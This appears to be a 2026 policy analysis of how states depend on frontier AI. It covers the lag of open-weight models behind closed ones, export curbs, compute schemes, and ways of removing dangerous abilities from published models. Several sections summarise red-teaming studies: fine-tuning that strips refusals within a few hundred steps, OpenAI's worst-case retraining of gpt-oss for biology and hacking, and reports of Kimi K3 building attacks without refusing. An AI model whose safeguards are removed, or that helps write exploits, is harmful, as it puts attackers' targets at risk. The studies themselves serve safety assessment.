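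Suppose a ministry gets 100 units of value a month from its model, and new releases would raise that by 2 units each month. If it had only API access, lost it and found no substitute for six months, it would lose more than 600 units. If it had the weights, it could keep running its current model and would lose 42 units over the same period. It would take two years without a new model to lose 600. Real progress is less regular, but the loss with weights should still start small and roughly quadruple when the wait doubles.

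Cyber defence is an exception. A model that translates letters will be as useful next year as it is today, but one that looks for software flaws becomes less useful if attackers have better models. If a state's enemies keep getting new models, its old weights could protect it less each month, even though they work as before.

A government can prepare for the possibility that Chinese developers stop releasing open-weight models. It can keep its own copies of the best weights and the software that runs them, and ensure that at least one domestic institution has the chips and staff to use them. This costs far less than training a frontier model. It would also limit what a foreign supplier could demand, because the supplier could threaten to withhold only future models.

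If Beijing stopped all new releases, it would slow the spread of stronger hacking tools, but everyone who has already downloaded DeepSeek or Kimi K3, including criminals, would still have their copies.

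## How far open models trail the frontier

An outside state that falls back on downloaded weights gets less capable models than the leading companies sell. Researchers usually measure the gap as a lag, the time by which the best open-weight model trails the best closed model, which outsiders can use only through servers that its developer controls. Estimates from the past year or so range from about three months to ten, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in definitions and tests.

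### Measuring a lag

To calculate a lag, researchers take a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks with a score, and fix a mark on it, such as 60%. They find the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that mark and count the months between the two releases. Then they repeat this for other marks and other benchmarks, and average the results:

$$\text{lag} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(t^{\,\text{open}}_i - t^{\,\text{closed}}_i\right)$$

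*N* is the number of marks, and the two *t*s are the dates when an open model and a closed model first reached mark *i*.

*How far behind are open models* (2026) applies this method to 17 benchmarks. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several marks. DeepSeek's R1 crossed several of the same marks on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Few benchmarks cover every important model, so the analysis discards a mark if a missing model would probably have changed the result.

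A lag of this kind covers only scores that open models have already reached. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compares models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. In June GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But Anthropic's Fable 5 was already at 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to get there. A ministry that has just lost access to the best closed model can't tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open one will match it.

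### Epoch AI's estimates

The lag used to be longer. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch AI now uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. At one point in 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model.

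In May 2026 Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. This is weak evidence that they had fallen further behind, because the interval around its earlier estimate already included four months and Epoch AI had since changed its method.

The estimated lag depends more on how near-ties are counted. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from randomly resampled test scores, and counts an open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of those reruns. If the open model's score had to be strictly higher, the lag would be six months. A state that wants a substitute as good as the original should probably plan on a six-month lag.

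### Cyber skills

The lag in hacking ability is also the time defenders have to repair their systems before an open model can do what today's best closed models do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, puts this lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

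The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of them, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also warns that the range doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the much larger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

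Open models haven't fully caught up with the frontier so far. British and American government testers jointly tested Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. Kimi K3 also helped develop attacks without refusing.

In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the top open model on its cyber index, 6 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber skills. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* presents this as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the finding covers only cyber skills.

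A model that trails the frontier by half a year can still do harm. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received the update.

### Delays to GLM and Kimi

In November Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, compared with a September range of three to six months from the software organisation Mozilla. It doesn't name a forecaster for the nine-month figure, which therefore deserves less weight than a measured lag. But the causes it gives are real. American companies had made distillation harder, and a US rule of 19 November restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

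Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, says the model has roughly 3 trillion parameters and is late partly because of the defences against distillation. The chip rule could delay its release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and says a new design lets it match models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

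Moonshot may face a longer delay. It rents its training computers, mostly from overseas providers, and has released a major model every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could stretch to a year or more if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, and that Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027.

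Longer intervals between open model releases raise the average lag, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last one was. Suppose an open model is three months behind on the day it comes out, and closed models keep improving steadily. With a new open model every six months, the lag grows from three months to nine before each release and averages six. With one every twelve months, it grows from three months to fifteen and averages nine. Releases from other open developers and smaller updates would reduce the lag somewhat.

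On 3 December Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. These are the newest measured lags, and both are shorter than nine months. But Raschka counts how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, while the nine months is a forecast of what the new restrictions will do. Tom's Hardware gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, a score of 65. How quickly an open model reaches 65 will show whether the measured lag or the nine-month forecast was the better guide.

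### Why the true gap may be larger

Depending on the benchmark, the lag can show almost any trend. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extrapolated the lags on the Artificial Analysis index, which reached zero on the date in the title. Dborin didn't believe this projection, because the average lag on 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had been in programming. On 3 December, the open model Raschka rated best was still three months behind.

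Developers also tune their models to public tests. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with published questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to what a customer would notice, and the gap on real work may be wider still. But the private figure may be slightly too high, because testers keeping their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores, and some private tests may have leaked to closed developers.

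Unreleased models are another source of bias. Epoch AI notes that leading closed companies do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the index shows. The released frontier is still the right comparison for dependence, because a hospital, for example, can't lose access to a model it never had. A security comparison also needs to include unreleased models, because the state that hosts them can still use them.

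AISI found open models cheap per token. A long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these costs are based on the developers' own prices for hosted access. A state that runs models itself and can afford only ordinary computers has to use smaller ones. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by up to a year, which may be the relevant lag for a poor health ministry.

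Staff and software matter as well. According to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026), Mozilla found that 51% of developers who use open models get them into production, compared with 63% of those who use closed models. Mozilla blames missing tools and lack of trust more than the models themselves.

### Why months can mislead

A buyer can't tell from a lag in months how much better the closed model is. A four-month lag is 5 index points if the frontier gains 15 points a year, and 10 if it gains 30.

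On Epoch AI's own index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 the following April, a pace of roughly 13 points a year. At that pace, the 8-point gap between open and closed models amounts to about seven months of progress rather than four. The generous rule for near-ties probably explains most of the difference.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) makes a similar conversion using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Mozilla puts the open models' lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so the closed models' tasks are longer by a factor of

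$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

If the length of tasks closed models can complete doubled twice as fast, the same 4.4-month lag would mean they could complete tasks about three times as long as open models could. Mozilla found that task length for open models was doubling faster, every 3.9 months, but that was before the November delays.

A factor of 1.74 matters only for long tasks. Mozilla thinks either kind of model will do for jobs under eight hours. By the benchmark method, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1. Yet in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich. "Nobody" is surely too strong, but they are right that an outside state should first ask whether an open model can do its work,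 and only then how far it trails.

### What a cut-off would cost

The dependence sum turns this into a loss. Take a service worth 100 units a month to a tax office, and suppose the supplier withdraws it. The office needs three months to set up an open model, which is worth 80 a month once it works. All the numbers are invented. Over a year the office loses

$$D = 3 \times 100 + 9 \times (100 - 80) = 480$$

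If the open model was already running when the service stopped, the office loses only the shortfall:

$$D = 12 \times (100 - 80) = 240$$

Being ready avoids a three-month wait for an open model worth 80 units a month, which saves 240 units. The wait may be longer if every office in the country looks for servers and engineers at once.

Keeping the open model ready has a cost, however. If the chance of a cut-off in any year is one in ten, the expected saving is 24 units a year, or 2 a month, which is very little to spend on idle machines. The office would do better to use the open model for routine letters from the start, so that it pays for itself, and keep the closed model for harder cases.

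### The frontier premium

In this example the closed model is worth 20 units a month more than the open one. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment call the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". They argue that countries not in the lead should base their choices on the size of this premium and the speed of frontier progress. Combining the two gives four scenarios.

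Chokepoint World is described as fast progress with a large premium. The names of the other three scenarios suggest the remaining combinations. Adopt for Advantage would fit slow progress with a small premium, where a country gains most by using cheap AI before its neighbours do. Transform or Die would fit fast progress with a small premium, where everyone can get the technology and the danger is adapting too slowly. Tiered Access would fit slow progress with a large premium, where the leading states can ration their best models by how much they trust each customer.

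The Carnegie authors concede that speed and premium are not fully independent. If progress comes mainly from huge amounts of compute, it will be fast and favour whoever has the most chips. The world may also move from one scenario to another, and a plan made for one can fail in the next. For example, a tax office that runs an open model on its own machines is well prepared while the premium is small, but much less so in Chokepoint World.

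In that scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others can't easily copy. The developers block distillation and keep their methods secret, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the American advantage over China grows rapidly. Washington then has the means and a motive to restrict the best models. The Carnegie authors think the best option for some countries may be a position in the supply chain that the United States needs. This could work for the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print advanced chips, but most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

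### If nothing leaks from a single project

Open models now trail the frontier by a few months, but that lag depends on rivals, published research, rented chips and distillation. A single project that published nothing would deprive other groups of the kind of help that let them copy AlphaFold 3 so quickly.

If the project also blocked distillation, copiers would have no other model as capable to copy. Currently, they can switch between models of similar capability. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's answers became harder to collect, according to a Reuters source cited in The Business Times.

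Suppose the project's model is worth 300 units a month to the same tax office, while the best open model is still worth 80. After a cut-off, the office loses 2,880 units over a year if it needs three months to set up the open model, and 2,640 if the open model is already running. Having it ready still saves 240 units, which was half the loss in the earlier example but is only 8% of the loss here. The open model can still handle letters as well as before, but it barely weakens the threat of a cut-off and can't do work that requires the project's model. It might be close to useless for cyber defence against an attacker who has the project's model.

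The gap may not grow so large, for several reasons. Employees leave, governments steal secrets, and a rival that knows something is possible has a better idea of where to look. Open developers also make original advances. Moonshot, for example, has attributed Kimi K3's performance to its own changes to the architecture and rejected suggestions that it came from distillation. A project without competitors might also progress more slowly. But an outside state can't rely on these possibilities to keep essential services such as hospitals running.

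The project could instead choose the lag, for example by publishing each model's weights a year after the model entered service. If the frontier gained 15 points a year, outsiders would be 15 points behind. They would have a fallback they could plan around, but hackers would have access to the same weights.

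## Models with dangerous abilities removed

A single project could publish a newer model that lacks the dangerous abilities, rather than a year-old one. For example, the newer model might program well but be unable to break into a network. Two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Tencent, tried something like this in the autumn of 2026. How long such a limit lasts depends mostly on how the developer imposes it.

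### Four ways to limit a model

A developer can train a model for one task only. AlphaFold predicts protein structures and can't write malicious code, and turning it into a hacking tool would mean building a different model. This kind of limit still holds after the model is published, but the task itself can be dangerous. A model trained only to find software flaws would also be useful to attackers.

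A developer can also filter text about a dangerous subject out of the training data before training starts. The model never learns the subject, so its weights contain little for a downloader to uncover. Anyone who wants the missing ability has to find suitable material and train the model on it.

In the third method, the developer takes a model that has finished ordinary training and trains it to refuse dangerous requests, or tries to make it forget what it knows about them. Both approaches usually leave much of the knowledge in the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) say in *Deep Ignorance* that people who hold the weights can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, each of which adjusts the weights slightly.

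Finally, a provider can run filters on its own server, like the classifiers that distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5. These filters are separate programs from the model, so they offer no protection once somebody runs the weights elsewhere.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues warned in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that no known method could reliably stop downloaders from getting round a developer's safeguards, and that downloaders could also train the model in dangerous abilities it never had. Filtering the training data partly addresses the first problem, but it can only make it harder for downloaders to add new dangerous abilities.

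### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien and his colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained some on all the data and others on a version without documents related to biological weapons.

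The filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms. The strictest version dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version passed some of these documents to a small classifier and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. The standard multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and made a harder version that didn't show the choices together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on other subjects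 did not noticeably fall.

The filtered models also resisted tampering. The team retrained them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. They withstood this retraining more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards.

The team also retrained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge afterward, but a leading method for removing knowledge from trained models quickly stopped working. A university that adapts an open model to its own language could therefore accidentally undo that kind of safeguard.

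Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding the forgetting method helped, but no defence the team tried withstood a combined attack. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right passage could often read it without the model's help.

They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone who can run a hundred could run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training material to be harder to get. The harmless biology collection they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

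The experiment has two larger gaps. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a filtered model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from what remains. The tests of general knowledge also left out virology and medical genomics, because those subjects overlap with the dangerous material. So the experiment doesn't show how much less useful a filtered model would be to a health ministry during an epidemic. Providing that kind of help is one of the better reasons to share AI with a poor country.

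### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tried to make the model as dangerous as possible. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes tests that imitated an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but not enough to train such a model from scratch.

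Further training easily reduced the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to near zero and left its other abilities intact. OpenAI then trained the model to be better at biology and, separately, at hacking.

The biology scores rose a good deal, partly because the model had stopped refusing and partly because it had learned to use a web browser better. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on three of OpenAI's four tests, and beat it by one point on the fourth. On outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1.

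Training on 264 practice challenges hardly improved the model's hacking, and its gains on professional challenges were within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero unless it had hints.

OpenAI uses the label "High" for models that could, for example, give novices real help in making a known biological weapon. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High in both fields. OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in that conclusion. But the comparison with rival open models probably exaggerated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download, because the team did not retrain those models in the same way.

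Filtering also worked less well in these tests than O'Brien and colleagues had found. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half. It hadn't done this for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability, yet the two did about equally well in biology once neither refused. This is probably because important facts appear in many documents, so a model can learn them from half the copies. To keep a model ignorant of something, a developer probably has to remove nearly all the training material about it.

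All this concerns one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added only a little to the one before. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox show how much more capable open models have become since then.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, about a week after Beijing proposed restricting exports of AI hacking tools. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company found hacking material in two stages of training, both in the text used to train the model and in the practice tasks on which it learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed this material from both stages but kept general programming.

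Moonshot also trained a similar version without these precautions. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%. If the score is a success rate, the filtering doubled the failure rate, from about one in ten to one in five. But The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor, and that nobody had independently verified the results.

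Its predecessor, Kimi K3, is therefore a useful guide to what K3.1 Pro can probably do. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, reports that in its joint tests with Britain's AI Security Institute, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits in the 41 Chrome tasks, while the leading American models achieved 20. The British institute nonetheless judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network.

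If Moonshot's figures are right, the new model is better at hacking than one that could already do this. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro could meet that standard and still be more dangerous than anything a criminal could previously download, because the strongest hacking models are closed. Filtering slowed the growth of this public danger but didn't reverse it.

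Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company kept material on finding and fixing flaws but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign that the model posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and judged that it could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. Tencent also said that Hy4 has extensive knowledge of biology but is weaker than some leading models at designing open-ended experiments, according to UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*.

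These reports don't compare Hy4's scores with and without the filtering, so readers can't tell how much the filtering achieved. Hy4 may be poor at hacking because of what Tencent removed, or because it is a weaker model in general. Tencent promised to publish the weights and a report on its safety tests later.

Both companies describe the model as they built it, but an attacker would retrain it before using it. OpenAI tested a retrained model in 2025. Until somebody publishes such a test of K3.1 Pro or Hy4, an outside government should treat the reduced scores as the minimum the model can do. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material offers "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

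### Attack and defence use the same skills

Tencent's filter shows how hard it is to separate attack from defence. The deleted material covered exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing, according to The Straits Times. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code, which is how analysts study a virus. A hospital's security staff do both, or hire somebody who does. Hy4 can still find flaws, which is how many attacks begin.

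Hacking ability also depends on general skill. When gpt-oss failed at hacking, the cause was usually an ordinary mistake, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too early on a promising approach. A developer that fixes these faults for its programming customers also makes the model better at hacking, whatever it has deleted from the training data. This may be why K3.1 Pro outscored its predecessor despite the filtering.

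O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. It seems to work badly against general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. Cyber skill is in between, since some of it is specialised knowledge and much is patient programming. Biology looks like the better candidate for a lasting limit, because a model can be useful to almost everyone without knowing how to make a pathogen more infectious.

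Developers can also deliberately add cyber skill through later training. Alibaba Security AGI Lab's *XekRung Technical Report* (2026) describes a specialised security model built with large amounts of artificial training data, several stages of further training and the lab's own tests to guide each revision. Most criminals couldn't match this effort, but a government hacking unit might. Limits on published weights are therefore best seen as protection against amateurs and small gangs.

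### Releasing weights in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, proposes a tiered system in which most models would stay free to download. If a model crossed a set danger threshold but was valuable for science, only vetted researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank give data only to approved applicants. Other researchers could work in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use the model but can't copy its weights. National AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds and the tests.

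A tier could also change over time. Seger and colleagues suggest that a model too dangerous to publish today may become safe later, once society has better defences. A developer might delay publishing a model that finds software flaws until hospitals and power companies have used it to fix flaws in their own systems.

Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the scheme. If a thief copies the model from one of 500 approved laboratories, it is effectively public and nobody can recall it. The sandbox is safer for this reason, but its users depend on the host as much as any API customer does.

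The scheme also needs most developers to take part, because a company gains little safety by withholding an ability that a competitor gives away. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make biological and other weapons. That summer an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, was free to download. The tests behind Anthropic's warning were not public, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

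A single project would have no competitor at its level, so its access tiers could remain effective. They would also restrict outside states more, because those states could no longer get a similar model elsewhere. Özcan and her colleagues ask whether some models will eventually be too dangerous for any open tier, leaving most of the world without them, and they accept that this may be the safest course. A government denied access could reasonably ask who set the threshold. Few countries have an institute able to check the tests, and the state that hosts the project would keep the full model.

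Resentment would be easier to avoid if the weaker version were weaker only where necessary. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and connect it to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. A national virus laboratory could then get full answers while the public used the filtered model without the library. This works because a filtered model can still use information it is given, which is otherwise the main weakness of filtering. It works less well if the weights are public, because anyone who stole the library could use it with their own copy of the model.

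### Defensive models in return for restraint

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on benefit-sharing as a bargaining tool, suggests that the United States could offer rival states narrow models that mainly help defenders. In return, the rivals would make credible commitments to stop certain high-risk AI development and not to steal the weights of American models. They would get some of the security that AI brings without having to build the most dangerous systems themselves.

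Removing dangerous abilities works best where defence is separate from attack. A model that spots unusual outbreaks early, for example, does little for an aggressor. The approach works less well for cyber defence, because a model that finds flaws in software used in Beijing could reveal the same flaws in software used in Washington.

A rival would also have to trust a model supplied by the United States. Using it through an American server would reveal the rival's software and weaknesses to the country it most wanted protection from, so it would want the weights, which the United States could never take back. Even with the weights, a careful defence ministry might not use the model for fear of hidden behaviour.

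Another problem is that the rival would be giving up an AI programme that takes years to rebuild, in return for a security model that needs regular updates from its competitor. The essay suggests phased steps that each side can reverse, so China might halt part of its programme without dismantling it. It also says that ordinary benefits may not be enough to make China stop, and that the United States might have to share power, such as control rights over its most advanced models. This is probably right, because China already has capable models of its own and would be unlikely to stop in exchange for a narrow one.

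Most outside states have no frontier programme to give up, so they cannot offer this kind of restraint in a bargain. The essay describes a smaller bargain for American allies, which could receive monitored access to private frontier models if they acted at home against the spread of AI weapons. Many governments could make that commitment, but their access would be metered, and the United States could end it at any time.

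## Public compute and rented data centres

Unlike metered access, a compute allotment does not include a model. The recipient chooses one, usually by downloading open weights such as GLM-5.3, and can replace it without asking anyone. The recipient can also keep its data away from AI companies and train its own model. Some API providers let customers fine-tune a model, but the provider normally keeps the resulting weights.

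How much of this freedom a state gets depends on where the chips are and who owns them.

### Shared, owned and rented chips

A group of governments can build a public supercomputer and let researchers and companies apply for hours on it. Users don't have to own or maintain the machine, but a committee decides who gets time, and the work stops when the hours run out.

A state, or a company in it, can buy chips and install them at home. This is the most expensive and slowest option. Once the chips are installed, the supplier can't ordinarily switch them off, but the owner still depends on the supplier for repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips.

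A state can also rent capacity in a data centre abroad, or in one at home that a foreign company runs. Renting is quick, but the owner can end the contract and the owner's government can forbid it. The data is also less private. For example, the 2018 US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store overseas.

### Europe's AI factories

The largest shared scheme is EuroHPC, a body through which the European Union and more than 30 countries buy supercomputers together. The EU gets time on each machine in proportion to what it paid, up to half the total, and the countries that paid the rest get the remaining time. Estonia, for example, has a share in LUMI, a machine in Finland that Estonia could hardly have built alone.

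EuroHPC's most powerful machine, JUPITER, opened in Jülich, Germany, in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips. It cost roughly €500 million, and the EU paid half.

Between December 2024 and October 2025, EuroHPC chose 19 sites as "AI factories", supercomputing centres with staff who help companies train and use models. It also chose 13 smaller "antennas", which get remote time on a partner factory's machine. Some antennas are in non-EU countries such as Moldova, Serbia and North Macedonia, so the scheme already shares compute with states that could not host a large machine.

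Start-ups and small companies in the EU or an associated country can use the AI factories for free. One quick route offers up to 50,000 chip-hours over three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously. Larger projects face a longer review. One of them trained EuroLLM-9B, a model for all the EU's official languages, on 400 H100 chips in Barcelona.

Many projects share each EuroHPC machine, so no team can use a whole one for months at a time. To address this, the EU plans to build "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each, and at the start of 2026 it changed EuroHPC's founding law to allow them. They will take years to build. EuroHPC protects its users from foreign AI companies' decisions, but it leaves Europe dependent on American chips because the existing machines run mostly on chips from Nvidia and AMD.

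### India's subsidised processors

India subsidises computing time on chips that companies own. Its government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Indian data-centre companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks offer their chips through a government portal, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for approved users. Start-ups, universities, students and public bodies can apply.

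The original target was 10,000 chips. By late 2025 companies had offered more than 38,000, and in February 2026 the government announced another 20,000. The total mixes H100s with older and weaker chips, so it overstates what a large training run could use. The average subsidised price in 2025 was 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) an hour. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s for six months to train Indian-language models.

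This approach gave India a large supply of compute quickly, because the state did not have to build data centres. The chips are in India and belong to companies under Indian law, so no foreign provider can close a user's account. But the companies can sell the computing time to other customers once a subsidised contract ends, and the price stays low only while the government funds the subsidy.

### The US-UAE agreement

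The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money and electricity but needed American permission to import chips. In May 2025 the two governments signed an AI cooperation framework and announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would build it. OpenAI was to use a 1-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

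Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them and American companies the rest, so most of the chips in the country would be American-owned.

Approval of the UAE's chip purchases depended on its commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Few other outside states could make a similar commitment.

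In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, moved the UAE into a group of countries with easier access to American technology. It kept the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempted a list of approved recipients, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the armed forces. State-owned companies do not qualify, and neither do the agencies' contractors or grant recipients.
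- **Eight American companies**, including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.
- **G42 and its cloud company Core42**, for 270 days. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list.

Other Emirati companies can apply, but National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the procedure undefined. BIS promises to review each request within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

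By late 2026 the Emirati government's position was fairly secure, but that of G42, its leading AI company, was temporary. G42's approval will expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). If it expires, G42 would not automatically lose the chips it has already installed, but it would need a licence to import more. The requirement that G42 become American or reapply also gives Washington a say in how the company is organised.

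The UAE also has some leverage, because it controls the land and the power supply and could seize the machines in a crisis. But it would then have to run them without American engineers or replacement chips, and it would probably never receive another shipment.

### What 10,000 chips can train

To estimate what an allotment can train, multiply the number of chips *n*, the speed of each chip *r*, the share of that speed a training run really achieves *u*, and the running time in seconds *t*. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Training achieves perhaps 35% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. For 10,000 H100s over 90 days, the total is:

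$$C = n\,r\,u\,t = 10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{25}$$

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The allotment could therefore provide enough compute to train GPT-4 in three months, but would need more than four and a half years to provide enough for Grok 4. Developers have not published figures for the leading models of 2026.

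The same assumptions give rough totals for the public schemes, if every chip performs like an H100 and stays busy throughout:

| Allotment | Chips and time | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC's quick route | 50,000 chip-hours | $6 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Sarvam's grant from IndiaAI | 4,096 chips for six months | $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| The worked example | 10,000 chips for 90 days | $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
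| All of JUPITER | 24,000 chips for 90 days | $6.5 \times 10^{25}$ |

The Indian grant is surprisingly large, roughly equal to the $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations behind the largest published Chinese model. Compute for the final training run is therefore not the only thing that separates India from the best open developers. Those developers can also draw on many earlier experiments, which need compute as well. A state that spends its whole allotment on one run has no compute left if the run fails.

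The example comes to 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $16 million at India's subsidised price or about $43 million at an unsubsidised $2 an hour. Many governments could afford either, but they would also need a team to use the chips.

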